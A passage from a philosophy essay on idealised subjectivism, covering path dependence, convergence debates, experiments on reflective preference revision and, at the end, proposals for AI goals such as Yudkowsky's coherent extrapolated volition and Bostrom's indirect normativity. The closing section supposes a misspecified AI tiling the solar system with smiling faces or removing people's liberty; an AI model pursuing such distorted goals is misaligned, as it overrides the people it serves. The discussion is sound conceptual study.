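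Carlsmith's experience machine makes the line harder to draw. People who spend time in it feel such bliss that they come to regard that bliss as the highest good. The machine rewards the brain in the same way as travel or love, but more strongly. Someone who cares more about friendship than about pleasure might refuse to try it for fear of addiction. Yet, like Sobel with his untasted pineapple, she doesn't know what she is refusing. If full information includes acquaintance with every experience, her idealised self has to enter the machine and may never again care much about anything outside it.

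Suppose a second novel turns egoists into altruists just as reliably. A fully informed reader has read both, and the one she read last determines whether she is an egoist or an altruist.

### The order of experiences

Philosophers call it *path dependence* when the endpoint of reflection depends on the order in which information and experiences arrive. This can occur even when neither of two experiences reverses the other. For example, Nora initially divides her concern between pleasure and achievement, with a weight of 0.5 on each, and two experiences can change the weight she puts on pleasure.

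- *Experience A* is a month in a strict monastery. It halves the weight if the weight is below 0.6. If Nora is more attached to pleasure than that, it does nothing.
- *Experience B* is a summer of music, good food and old friends. It adds 0.3.

If the monastery comes first, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25, then rises to 0.55 after the summer. If the summer comes first, the weight rises to 0.8 and stays there after the monastery. In both cases, Nora has had the same two experiences and knows the same things about them.

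The difference affects what is best for her. Suppose that a beach holiday scores 8 for pleasure and 2 for achievement, while a mountain trek scores 4 and 9. If pleasure has a weight of 0.55 and achievement 0.45, the trek scores higher overall, by 6.25 to 5.3. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the beach holiday scores higher, by 6.8 to 5.

In this example, the order matters even more if Nora keeps repeating both experiences. If she begins with the monastery and keeps alternating, the weight after each summer rises towards 0.6 without reaching it, and each return to the monastery cuts it to just under 0.3, so the weight never settles. If she begins with the summer, her second summer raises the weight to its maximum of 1, where it stays.

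The order of Nora's experiences makes no difference if each one closes a fixed share of the gap between her present weight and one common target. Suppose the target is 0.7, one experience closes half the gap, and another closes a quarter of it. If the larger correction comes first, the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.625. If the smaller one comes first, it goes from 0.5 to 0.55 and then to 0.625. Either order leaves ½ × ¾, or three eighths, of the original gap. Someone who began at 0.9 would approach 0.7 from above, and after enough such experiences her weight and Nora's would be almost the same. Agreement in the endpoint between different starting points, orders or procedures is called *convergence*.

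This agreement depends on the common target. If one experience moved Nora halfway towards 0.7 and another moved her halfway towards 0.3, she would end at 0.45 or 0.55, depending on which came last. Even when the order of experiences makes no difference, people may not converge. If one experience adds 0.1 and another adds 0.2, their order is irrelevant, but two people who start 0.2 apart will stay 0.2 apart.

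A realist can easily explain why there might be a common target. Perhaps 0.7 is how much pleasure really matters, and each experience reveals a little more of this. A subjectivist has to explain it by something about the people themselves, such as needs that nearly all human beings share. That could be right for some values. But many of the events that shape people's values look more like Nora's monastery, which affects only those who aren't yet committed. A man who falls in love with an admirer of the Stoics may read Seneca at twenty-five, when his ambitions are still unformed, instead of at sixty. Psychologists have measured some of the effects of order on real judgements.

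### Whether all rational people would agree

Disagreement between people is less of a problem for idealising subjectivism than Nora's disagreement with herself. The view is about what is valuable for a person, so it can allow that different things are valuable for different people. But Michael Smith claimed in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that nobody has any reasons for action unless all fully rational people would converge in their desires.

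Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, explains why he required convergence. Desires are neither true nor false, and people can have coherent, general desires that are still idiosyncratic. If what is desirable depended on these idiosyncrasies, morality would vary from person to person. Smith believed morality was objective, but he didn't want to posit values beyond the natural world. Convergence seemed to give him objectivity without them, since everyone would reach the same desires by correcting their beliefs and making their desires coherent.

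One objection is that rational people needn't all like the same drinks. Smith replied that a preference for wine over beer is part of a person's circumstances. He prefers beer, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, a bar with good wine would give him a reason to go there. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) counts this reply as a strength of Smith's account, but shows how much agreement the account still needs. Sobel draws on Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste because he is willing to eat it in any situation in which he likes it, whereas his opposition to cruelty is an ideal because he opposes it even in a situation in which he would want to be cruel.

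Smith's convergence would require rational people to agree about which preferences are tastes and to share their ideals, including ideals that have nothing to do with morality. Some people, for example, want to dress well even if they stop caring how they look, but they don't think others are immoral or irrational for dressing badly. Sobel points out that full rationality would have to remove such personal ideals or make everyone share them.

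Smith thought there were grounds for optimism. People often come to agree through moral argument, and they have resolved disputes that once seemed hopeless. He suggested the best explanation was that they were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but that reasoning can reveal.

Sobel answers that much agreement has come about in other ways. People have accepted moral arguments that contained errors of fact and logic, often because the speaker was impressive or because those with most to lose could not easily object. Religious authority has also produced much consensus. Even honest argument usually takes place among people who already share words like "cruel" and "fair", and may only show them how much they agreed from the start. History would support Smith only if radically different cultures had come to agree because of facts and good reasoning. Even then, the evidence would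 cover only human beings, while Smith's claim covers every possible rational agent. It has to, Sobel observes, because otherwise we could make ourselves right by killing everyone who disagreed.

Hubin is even more pessimistic. He grants that two people who care only about their friends might both come to care about strangers if they looked for a relevant difference between friends and strangers and found none. But he sees no reason why someone who wants others to flourish for its own sake and someone who wants them to suffer for its own sake should ever agree, however long they deliberate. Reflection may even increase disagreement. Two voters who differ slightly over how steeply income tax should rise might each work out the principles behind their opinion, and one might become a radical egalitarian and the other a defender of free markets.

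Hubin thinks that if all human beings did converge, it might be because they are human and not because they are rational. They start with similar desires, and they may have an inborn tendency to seek agreement with the people around them. This matters a great deal to Smith, who wanted reasons that hold for any rational being, but less to someone who only wants to know what human beings would endorse on reflection. She could welcome the agreement while admitting that it rests on luck.

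Smith's other claim, that people would have no reasons at all without convergence, is harder to believe. It implies that if a single rational eccentric ended up with different desires, nobody would have a reason to avoid pain. Smith argued that a desire can't justify anything if having it is arbitrary. Sobel replies that his preference for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary in this sense and still gives him a reason to order chocolate. Smith also worried that people who discuss reasons would be talking past each other if each had their own reasons. But two outsiders can argue about what Amos has reason to do, just as they can argue about what red wine does to his liver. Both are talking about what Amos would want after deliberating well.

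Smith still thinks that morality is objective, but he now says that his original route to that conclusion leads to a dead end, and he argues from the nature of agency instead. Reflective agents are distinctive because they have and exercise capacities to know the world and to satisfy their desires in it, and he holds that this makes them all subject to the same moral requirements. The new argument relies less on predicting where people's reflections would lead. Smith still has to explain what is wrong with a coherent Caligula, who may be very good at knowing the world and satisfying his desires.

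Sharon Street holds that a person's reasons follow from that person's own evaluations, and that people have similar reasons only to the extent that their evaluations and circumstances are similar. An ideally coherent Caligula would therefore have conclusive reasons to torture people for fun, and nothing need be wrong with him by his own lights. Critics treat such cases as refutations. Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) takes up one of Parfit's strangest cases, a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday.

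Whether he is as irrational as he sounds depends largely on what happens when Tuesday arrives. If he starts to mind the pain at midnight, he will regret arranging to have the operation without an anaesthetic. Street points out that his selves are then effectively at war, because the earlier ones plot to make the Tuesday self suffer. This looks more like a conflict between several people than one person's mistake. If he doesn't mind the pain even on Tuesday, it may not be agony at all.

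*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, agrees that such changes of preference complicate the case and argues for a different interpretation. The complication disappears if we suppose that the man screams on Tuesday, hates what he feels, and still stands by his choice. It is hard to imagine him in enough detail to be sure what to think. Many people will nevertheless feel that he has a reason, which he fails to see, to avoid the agony. Street has to explain that feeling without endorsing it, for example by pointing out that our own horror of pain is the same on Tuesdays as on other days.

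Her position is consistent, and it doesn't rely on an agreement that nobody has shown to be likely. But it implies that Caligula and Amos might keep their values however much they reflected. Their opponents can still act on their own reasons, but they can't claim that Caligula is overlooking something his idealised self would see.

### Living with more than one answer

Suppose that nothing makes either of Nora's endpoints, 0.55 and 0.8, better than the other. She could accept that her values are indeterminate between them. Many useful concepts are vague, and some men are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. On this view, there is no fact about whether the beach or the trek is better for her. That is easy to accept about a holiday. It would be much more disappointing if the endpoints disagreed about whether to be an egoist, since she might have turned to idealisation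 to answer that question.

She could also rely on what the endpoints share. Both give pleasure more weight than she gives it now. A fortnight in a damp flat, which scores 2 for pleasure and 1 for achievement, ranks below both the beach and the trek at either weight. Carlsmith similarly expects that hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so such a life would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagree about much else. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal also relies on agreement, since it would have an AI act on humanity's extrapolated wishes where they cohere.

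But what most endpoints share depends on which endpoints one counts. Someone who lists ten procedures based on argument and two based on experience will find a majority for whatever values argument leads to. She also has to exclude brainwashing, which requires a neutral line between insight and manipulation, and that seemed to be missing. Demanding unanimity removes the need to count, but then one peculiar procedure can block any result. Even unanimous agreement might have a bad explanation. Carlsmith raises the possibility of an idea so captivating that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information. As with the shocking verdict about rejoicing at deaths, only a realist could easily say that something had gone wrong.

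Nora might do better to let her possible selves talk to each other before any of them reaches a verdict. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can visit any place or time and replay history with changes. In a more elaborate version, the ghost makes copies of itself, and some explore risky ideas while others supervise them. If Nora's two selves met, they would discover that they differ only because one went to the monastery in spring and the other in autumn, and each might then trust its own weight a little less. A copy who hadn't read the egoist novel could question those who had, and find out whether they had learned something or only stopped noticing other people.

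Consulting many trajectories would therefore catch some errors that following a single one would miss. But the copies would need rules for deciding whom to believe and how to settle disputes, and different rules might produce different results. If Nora asks which rules are best, she is again choosing a procedure, and has the same three ways to do it. Carlsmith also trusts the ghost most while it is not much cleverer than he is. As the ghosts' civilisation becomes harder to understand, he is less sure that their values have anything to do with his.

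Carlsmith concludes that the person must partly decide. He thinks many subjectivists treat the idealised self much as realists treat independent values, as something to discover and conform to. That attitude stops working once the person is fully informed. If she believes she should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has it, she learns nothing by asking what she would do, so she has to choose without trying to match a standard. Carlsmith thinks she will have made many such choices on the way there, including which books, machines and advisers to trust. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and the procedure that produced it.

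One worry is that such a choice would be arbitrary, as if Nora picked between 0.55 and 0.8 by tossing a coin. Carlsmith admits that he has no finished account of how it could be otherwise, but he notes that the person cares about the outcome, unlike someone picking between two identical things. More seriously for the argument from changed minds, if the friend may reject his idealised self's verdict, that verdict doesn't override his present one. Carlsmith accepts that idealised selves then give advice, which each person decides how far to follow. He also accepts that such choices are in a sense infallible, although he had made the same complaint about letting present attitudes fix the procedure. Nora can change her mind later, but if her earlier choice set the standard, her later choice replaces that standard without showing that the earlier choice was a mistake.

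A person may have reason to defer to idealised reflection even if nobody knows whether all the good procedures agree. If they do, she misses the answer by ignoring them. If they don't, no answer is better than another, so she loses nothing by deferring. The second half of this argument holds only for someone who has no firm values yet. If Phelps-Roper is sure that rejoicing at deaths is cruel, she could lose that conviction by submitting it to a procedure whose result may depend on which book she reads first. She could reflect more cautiously, using procedures she trusts to settle what she is unsure about while leaving her firmest convictions alone. But in 2009 her firmest convictions were the church's, and the same caution would have protected them.

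## What reflection does to people's evaluations in experiments

Nobody can rerun Phelps-Roper's life with the photograph from Somalia coming before the strangers on Twitter, but psychologists and economists can do something similar with smaller evaluations. They record what people prefer or judge, get them to think again, and see what changes. This can show whether reflection changes evaluations, whether people endorse the change, and, with more difficulty, whether different routes of reflection lead to the same evaluation.

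### Savage's correction

The statistician Leonard Savage described an early case, his own, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The economist Maurice Allais had given him two hypothetical choices, which Savage later laid out as lotteries with a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
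| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Like many people, Savage preferred A to B and D to C. Then he noticed that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same for both options in each pair. Without those tickets, A is identical to C and B to D, so he switched from D to C. He wrote that he had "corrected an error" by reversing his preference. He granted that preferences, being subjective, can't be in error in one important sense, but he thought they can be in a subtler sense.

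Savage was relying on the *sure-thing principle*, which says that an outcome two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them. Other people are harder to persuade. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented 29 people with arguments for and against the principle, using imaginary money, and most of those who had violated it didn't change their minds. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, repeated the test with 147 people and real payments, and the violations again persisted. A person who keeps A and D may have a reason, since drawing ticket 1 might feel much worse after turning down a certain fortune than after turning down an 11 per cent chance of one. She can then say that the two choices differ in a way that matters to her and that Savage left out.

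### Conflicting choices, side by side

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, looked for corrections like Savage's among 596 Cornell students. The students imagined investing for retirement and chose between plans that would leave them different amounts to spend each year. They faced the same choice in several forms. For example, one screen might show a gamble in two stages, and another only the overall probabilities. Half of a 50 per cent chance is a 25 per cent chance, so a student who chose differently on the two screens may have misread one of them. The researchers then showed her both answers and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. She could change one, both or neither.

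Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole exercise. Over the two sessions, their inconsistencies fell from 22.4 per cent of the possible cases to 8.4 per cent. Circular preferences, like the ideal adviser's among farming, nursing and sailing, fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. Some of the improvement wore off between the sessions.

The students may have been trying to please the researchers, who call this the central limitation of all such methods. As a check, the researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. Students revised these only 1.9 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for conflicting pairs, so the request to reconsider didn't by itself make them change their answers. But they could still have taken seeing a conflict as a hint that they had done something wrong.

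When students revised their choices and the researchers asked why, they said in 45.7 per cent of cases that they had made a mistake when they first chose. In another 38.4 per cent, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the principle in question, on the ground that deliberation had helped these students understand their own preferences. The second answer is more ambiguous, because a student who says she made a mistake thinks her new choice overturns the old one, while a student who says the questions changed what she wants may only mean that her preference is now different.

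Students who didn't resolve a conflict mostly said that the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. Violations hardly changed for the principle that a later investment choice shouldn't depend on whether the person had earlier turned down a safe option. The rate was 13.9 per cent at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. (The paper's introduction names a neighbouring principle as the exception, but its detailed results point to this one.) Perhaps these students, like those who resisted Savage's argument, thought that what they had given up was relevant.

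### Letting the principle give way

The Cornell researchers chose the principles themselves, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck (*When Choices Are Mistakes*, 2022) first asked their 110 participants, mostly Ohio State undergraduates, which of six principles they wanted to follow. One of the six was transitivity, which rules out circular preferences. Participants who accepted a principle agreed to have a choice made for them according to it, with real money at stake. About 85 per cent accepted each principle, while about 10 per cent accepted rules that prescribed the opposite.

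Accepting a principle didn't help people to follow it. People broke a principle in 30 per cent of the relevant choices if they had accepted it and in 24 per cent if they hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers then showed each participant every conflict between a principle she had accepted and the lotteries she had picked. She could change her choices, drop the principle, do both or leave things as they were. This is a small version of the search for reflective equilibrium, since she could revise either the general rule or the particular judgement.

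Of 468 conflicts between choices and principles, participants resolved 47 per cent by changing their choices to fit the principle and 13 per cent by dropping the principle. They left 37 per cent unresolved. When the rules were the opposite of these principles, participants dropped the rule more often than they obeyed it, so they weren't simply deferring to whatever rule was on the screen. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of these principles can be mistakes by a person's own standards, but don't claim that such violations generally are.

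Their follow-up with 500 people online gives some reason for that caution. It tested only the independence principle, a close relative of Savage's. Participants changed their choices to fit the principle in 31 per cent of conflicts and dropped it in 24 per cent. The figures for the opposite rule were almost the same, at 31 and 22 per cent. People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the principle as to drop it, while those who scored above average were evenly split. One would expect the reverse if clear thinking led everyone to Savage's conclusion.

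Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one principle at a time. They found that people were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit the principle than to fit its opposite in only two of the six cases, transitivity and the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. A diner violates the second if she orders beef when the menu offers beef, fish and pasta, but switches to fish on hearing that the pasta has run out. For the other four principles, the difference was too small or too uncertain to support that conclusion.

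They then ran a new experiment on the diner's principle with 451 people online. Participants who had accepted and broken the principle corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, against 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The effect is real but much smaller than in the original laboratory experiment. However, 51 per cent of participants had also accepted the opposite rule, which would reverse their own choice whenever a third option disappeared. It seems unlikely that so many people wanted that, so a good number probably did not understand what they were accepting.

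Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple principles but fail to notice violations of complicated ones, especially those involving lotteries within lotteries. They also describe violations of independence as a rejection of the principle. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because someone who can't see that she has broken a rule hasn't rejected it. The numbers alone can't show which explanation is right, since people would leave their choices uncorrected in either case.

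### A different procedure, a different majority

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the Ohio design had favoured the principles. A sensible rule looks better next to an absurd one, and calling it a "decision rule" may suggest that people ought to obey it. The design also gave people no reason to break the rules. For their own experiment in Bonn, they removed the opposite rules, called the principles "choice assistants", and let each person review all their choices under a principle at the same time, including those that had respected it.

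The experimenters also displayed the lotteries so that people could see what each would pay in the same draw. In one pair, both lotteries gave a 20 per cent chance of €30. The first also gave a 42 per cent chance of €9, the second gave a 38 per cent chance of €9, and otherwise they paid nothing. The first is better on the probabilities alone. But there was a 20 per cent chance that the first would pay nothing while the second paid €30, and a person who dreads that kind of regret might knowingly take the second.

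The 237 participants in the main analysis accepted the four principles at an average rate of 61 per cent, well below the Ohio figure. The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the participant later corrected it and ended up endorsing the principle, and as intentional if they repeated it and ended up rejecting the principle. By this standard, about 70 per cent of the clear cases were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes, but the two were about equal for the principle in the €30 example.

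This 70 per cent isn't directly comparable with Ohio's 47 per cent of conflicts resolved in the principle's favour, because the Ohio researchers offered revisions only to people who had already accepted the principle, while the Bonn researchers also included those who had rejected it. The Bonn researchers changed the lotteries, the wording and the review procedure as well, so it isn't clear which change mattered most. But each of these designs is a reasonable way of helping someone think about her choices, and a person who wanted to know what she would endorse on reflection could get a different answer depending on which design was used.

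Only the Cornell study had the same people reflect twice. If the students had merely been resolving conflicts, they might have done it differently each time, since conflicts can be resolved in more than one way, as in Hubin's example of the man with the five fruits. A student's choices in the two sessions agreed 68.1 per cent of the time before reconsideration and 72.2 per cent afterwards. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session, but even among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose only from 72.5 to 77.7 per cent.

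That is some evidence of convergence, because the questions came in a newly randomised order. But after students had reflected twice on the same sums, more than a fifth of their choices still differed between the two sets of answers. Reflection had made each set much more orderly but only slightly more like the other. When the researchers fitted a standard model of risk-taking to the choices, they found that random variation fell by 70 per cent after reflection, while the students' average attitude to risk showed no systematic change.

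### Moral judgements and practised reflectors

Gambles are convenient to study because researchers can say exactly when two choices conflict, but they are very different from the moral convictions behind Phelps-Roper's picketing. In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested the moral judgements of professional philosophers, who reflect for a living, and a comparison group of other academics. They gave both groups versions of the *trolley problem*. In one version, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the person can save the five only by pushing someone into its path. People who consider the pushing case first are more likely to judge the two cases alike.

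The order affected the philosophers no less than the other academics. It made just as much difference to those who said they already knew the problem, said they had held a stable opinion about it, or claimed expertise in it. The effect was no smaller when the researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about variants of the case and other ways of describing it. The philosophers also chose differently between two responses to an epidemic depending on whether the outcomes were described as lives saved or as deaths, although the numbers were the same.

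A short pause in an online survey allows little reflection, so it is not very surprising that the delay did not help. It is more troubling that experience did not help, since many of these people had presumably thought about such cases for years. Still, an effect of order on a whole group may come from a minority who were unsure. The study also measured only first answers, and philosophers who saw both orders and learned that the order had influenced them might have gone on to agree. The result shows that the path people take can affect their initial judgments, as it did for Nora, but not that the effect would last through further reflection.

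Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) raised a different doubt, about what it means to endorse an evaluation. They asked 160 people to rate how far they agreed with a series of moral statements, some about general principles and others about issues in the news. When participants turned back to discuss their answers, a trick in the questionnaire had replaced two of the statements with their opposites but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that a thing was wrong now seemed to have agreed that it was permissible.

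Of these participants, 69 per cent missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answer on at least one. Some may have noticed and been too embarrassed to object, but people who are only being polite don't usually volunteer a coherent argument.

The same group, with other colleagues, later tried a similar trick with political opinions, first on 140 people and then on 232. Participants corrected only about half of the false answers. Those who accepted them tended to shift towards the false position, and the shift was still there a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those the researchers had asked to give reasons.

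This is a problem for anyone who takes reflective endorsement as a sign that an evaluation is really a person's own. Asking people for reasons, which seems to invite reflection, strengthened attitudes that had come from a swapped piece of paper. If the researchers had reversed a different statement, the same people might well have argued themselves into a different view. The participants had false information about what they had said, so an idealisation that corrects all factual errors would rule out the trick, but not the habit it exposed of finding a good case for whatever they think they believe.

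### Forecasting one's own change

Deferring to a later self requires some idea of how that self will differ. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) argued that people underestimate how much they will change, which they called the *end-of-history illusion*. In studies with more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, they asked some people how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the last ten years, and others how much they would change in the next ten. They then compared the forecasts of people at one age with the recollections of people ten years older, such as thirty-year-olds with forty-year-olds. At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years younger expected. Participants would also pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but $80 to see, today, the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

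Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured it. Suppose everyone's concern for tradition will rise or fall by two points over the next decade, and nobody can tell which. Even a person who is sure she will change can do no better than forecast her present score, so the forecasts imply no change. Ten years later, everyone correctly reports a change of two points. The researchers would find a large gap even though nobody had been under an illusion.

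The comparison also relies on memory. People may exaggerate how different they used to be, perhaps because they like to think they have grown. Quoidbach and his colleagues checked this against a survey that followed the same adults over time, and found that actual change in personality was closer to what people remembered than to what they predicted. This answers the concern well for personality but doesn't settle it for values. A better test would ask people to forecast their own values, giving a range as well as a single figure, and then follow them over time.

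Even a modest illusion that one's values have settled would matter to the argument for idealised values. Parfit's young nobleman took precautions because he foresaw that his ideals might fade. Someone who feels that her values have settled will take no precautions, and may also stop looking for reasons to revise them. The evidence so far suggests that this feeling is common at every age, so it seems to be a poor sign that reflection has finished.

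### Why the later answer could still be wrong

To show that reflection improves people's evaluations, an experimenter would need to know which evaluations are better. If a student misreads a 25 per cent chance as 50 per cent, researchers can check her revised answer against the right one. They have no right answer to check against when the question is whether regret is worth avoiding or whether one may push a man in front of a trolley. They can measure consistency, confidence, stability and agreement, but a mistaken view can have all four. Amos, for example, would do very well in an experiment on consistency and still be just as pleased by disasters afterwards.

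A realist would say that the experimenter lacks independent access to the facts about value. For a subjectivist, the fully idealised verdict determines which evaluations are correct, but nobody in these studies has come near to giving one. Benjamin and colleagues draw on philosophers such as Railton and Smith for the idea that idealised preferences matter, and then assume that preferences formed in somewhat better conditions are closer to the ideal ones. They acknowledge that this assumption could fail.

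A person who learns a little more can end up further from the preference she would have if fully informed. Suppose a woman wants to buy a house, then learns that it has damp and no longer wants it. If she had also learned that the seller has already paid for the repairs, she would have wanted it again. Benjamin and colleagues looked for reversals of this kind as their students went through successive rounds of reconsideration, and found none within a session. That is reassuring about the choices they studied, but each session took most students only about an hour, and no student learned anything new about old age.

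Short exercises can still count against particular claims about ideal reflection. If philosophers with years of practice are as affected by the order in which cases are presented as everyone else, a theory can't assume that practice removes the effect. But short exercises are much weaker evidence about what ten more years of reflection would do. Phelps-Roper left the church almost three years after she felt a pang at Brittany Murphy's death. An experimenter who interviewed her a week after the death would have recorded that reflection had confirmed her belief in the church's teaching.

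## Extrapolated and reflectively endorsed values as goals for AI systems

An engineer who builds a powerful AI has to give it a goal, whether or not philosophers have settled what makes things valuable. The simplest goal is to follow instructions, but people can ask for the wrong thing by mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he wrongly guesses box A and asks for it. A helper who knows that the diamond is in box B could follow Fred's instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B.

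He gives four descriptions of what goes wrong if Fred gets box A: Fred would be disappointed; he would later wish he had chosen box B; he wanted the diamond, and wanted box A only because he thought the diamond was in it; and he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. All four favour box B, so the example doesn't show which of them matters. They support different choices when a choice changes the person who makes it. Harman's fourteen-year-old would look back gladly on having conceived a child, but she isn't missing a fact that would lead her to conceive one now.

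Fred can recover from choosing the wrong box, but the designers of a very powerful AI might not get a second try. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that learns to make people smile and fills the solar system with tiny smiling faces. If its programmers wrote down ten moral principles instead, they would leave out most of the hundreds of things people care about, and the AI might keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty. Even a complete list of present values would include present errors. Yudkowsky applies the argument from changed minds to humanity as a whole: he suspects that later generations will see some ordinary practice of today as we now see slavery, and he wants the AI to find out which one.

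### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up in one another's company. The AI would estimate this from detailed models of people's minds. Each condition deals with a different failing:

- *Knowing more* corrects mistakes like Fred's about the diamond.
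- *Thinking faster* covers what a person would work out with more time. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought, and prefer it.
- *Being more the people we wished we were* deals with motives that people disown. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. Really he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.
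- *Growing up farther together* allows for the way people change one another. The AI shouldn't model each person as if she did all her thinking alone in a padded cell.

The condition about wished-for selves works well for Fred because most readers share his low opinion of hatred. In 2009, though, Phelps-Roper wished she were the kind of person who could rejoice at a stranger's death without a pang. If the AI had started from that wish, it would have removed the pang. Yudkowsky suggests starting instead by working out what a person would count as wise if she knew more and thought faster, then asking that wiser person the same question, and so on until the answers settle. They may not settle, just as the weight Nora gave to pleasure didn't when she began with the monastery. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting points might lead to different places, and he doesn't mind as long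 as each is a good place to live.

He uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability. If chance events will determine whether someone wants a banana tomorrow, her volition about the banana is spread over both answers. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when she wouldn't want the banana if she got it but would complain if she didn't. Pettigrew's Cheragh, who will regret whatever she decides about her novel, is also muddled. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, so the distance is short. At medium distance, he would find the answer obvious only after long education and argument. At long distance, he couldn't understand it at all, as Carlsmith couldn't understand his galaxy-sized self's patterns of light.

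The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes *cohere*. Roughly, many people must want the same thing, their wishes must be neither muddled nor spread out, and few others may strongly oppose it. A strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might therefore block a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose humanity's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons no one alive could follow. Yudkowsky thinks the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. By the same rule, the AI might protect the galaxy-sized Carlsmith's patterns of light but wouldn't build them for him.

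In a remark quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" restricts the AI to acting on the parts of a person's or humanity's wishes that cohere, and doesn't predict that they will. Where wishes don't cohere, the AI leaves people's options open. If hardly anything coheres, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

The proposal therefore needs a weaker claim than step 4 of the argument for idealised values, since people's idealised selves have to agree about only some things. But how much they agree depends on how the AI extrapolates them, and the programmers have to choose a method before they have any extrapolated verdict to consult. Carlsmith thought subjectivists had no satisfactory way to make this choice.

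Yudkowsky responds by making the method replaceable. He calls it an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure meant mainly to find out what procedure people would want in its place. Before he had finished the text, he began to worry that if every large change needed wide agreement, humanity might be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He therefore reclassified his rules about coherence as ones people might later choose to live under. This makes the programmers' mistakes easier to correct but weakens the protection for minorities. He admits that if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent.

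Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the result of extrapolation would have moral authority, so someone who disagreed with it would have no obligation to change her mind. His main defence is fairness. The programmers have no right to a larger say than anyone else, so they should refer the question to humanity. One could accept this defence without believing that idealised verdicts constitute value, or even that they are especially reliable. But if fairness were the only consideration, the programmers could hold a vote. He prefers extrapolation because of a further claim about better perspectives, namely that he thinks people's present decisions often conflict with what they would want on reflection.

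### Indirect normativity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general strategy *indirect normativity*, a term his book *Superintelligence* (2014) made familiar. The designers specify a process for working out what the AI should value, rather than stating the values themselves. They leave the AI to carry out the process because a much more intelligent system should be better placed than they are to get the answer right. Yudkowsky's proposal is one such process. Bostrom also considered telling the AI to do what is morally right. A moral realist might prefer that instruction, because the AI would then be trying to track value directly. But if realism is false, the instruction may not refer to anything, so it would need something like humanity's extrapolated wishes as a fallback.

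Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, tried in 2012 to define such a goal precisely enough for a machine. His proposal starts with a detailed record of a particular person's brain, which is used to define mathematically how that person would respond to any input. It then imagines the person in a virtual room with an immensely powerful computer and as much time as they like. Eventually the person writes down a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the AI's goal is to maximise that function. Nobody runs the simulation, so the AI has to estimate what the person would write, much as a mathematician can have good reason to bet on a conjecture before anyone has proved it.

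This definition doesn't use words such as "good" or "wise", but it depends heavily on how one person would behave in very strange circumstances. He might build copies of himself, design better minds to advise him, or go mad, and whatever he finally wrote would be the goal. Christiano didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) counted coherent extrapolated volition among the candidates for the best solution, but thought it might be very hard to implement and looked for something easier.

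### Asking the person afterwards

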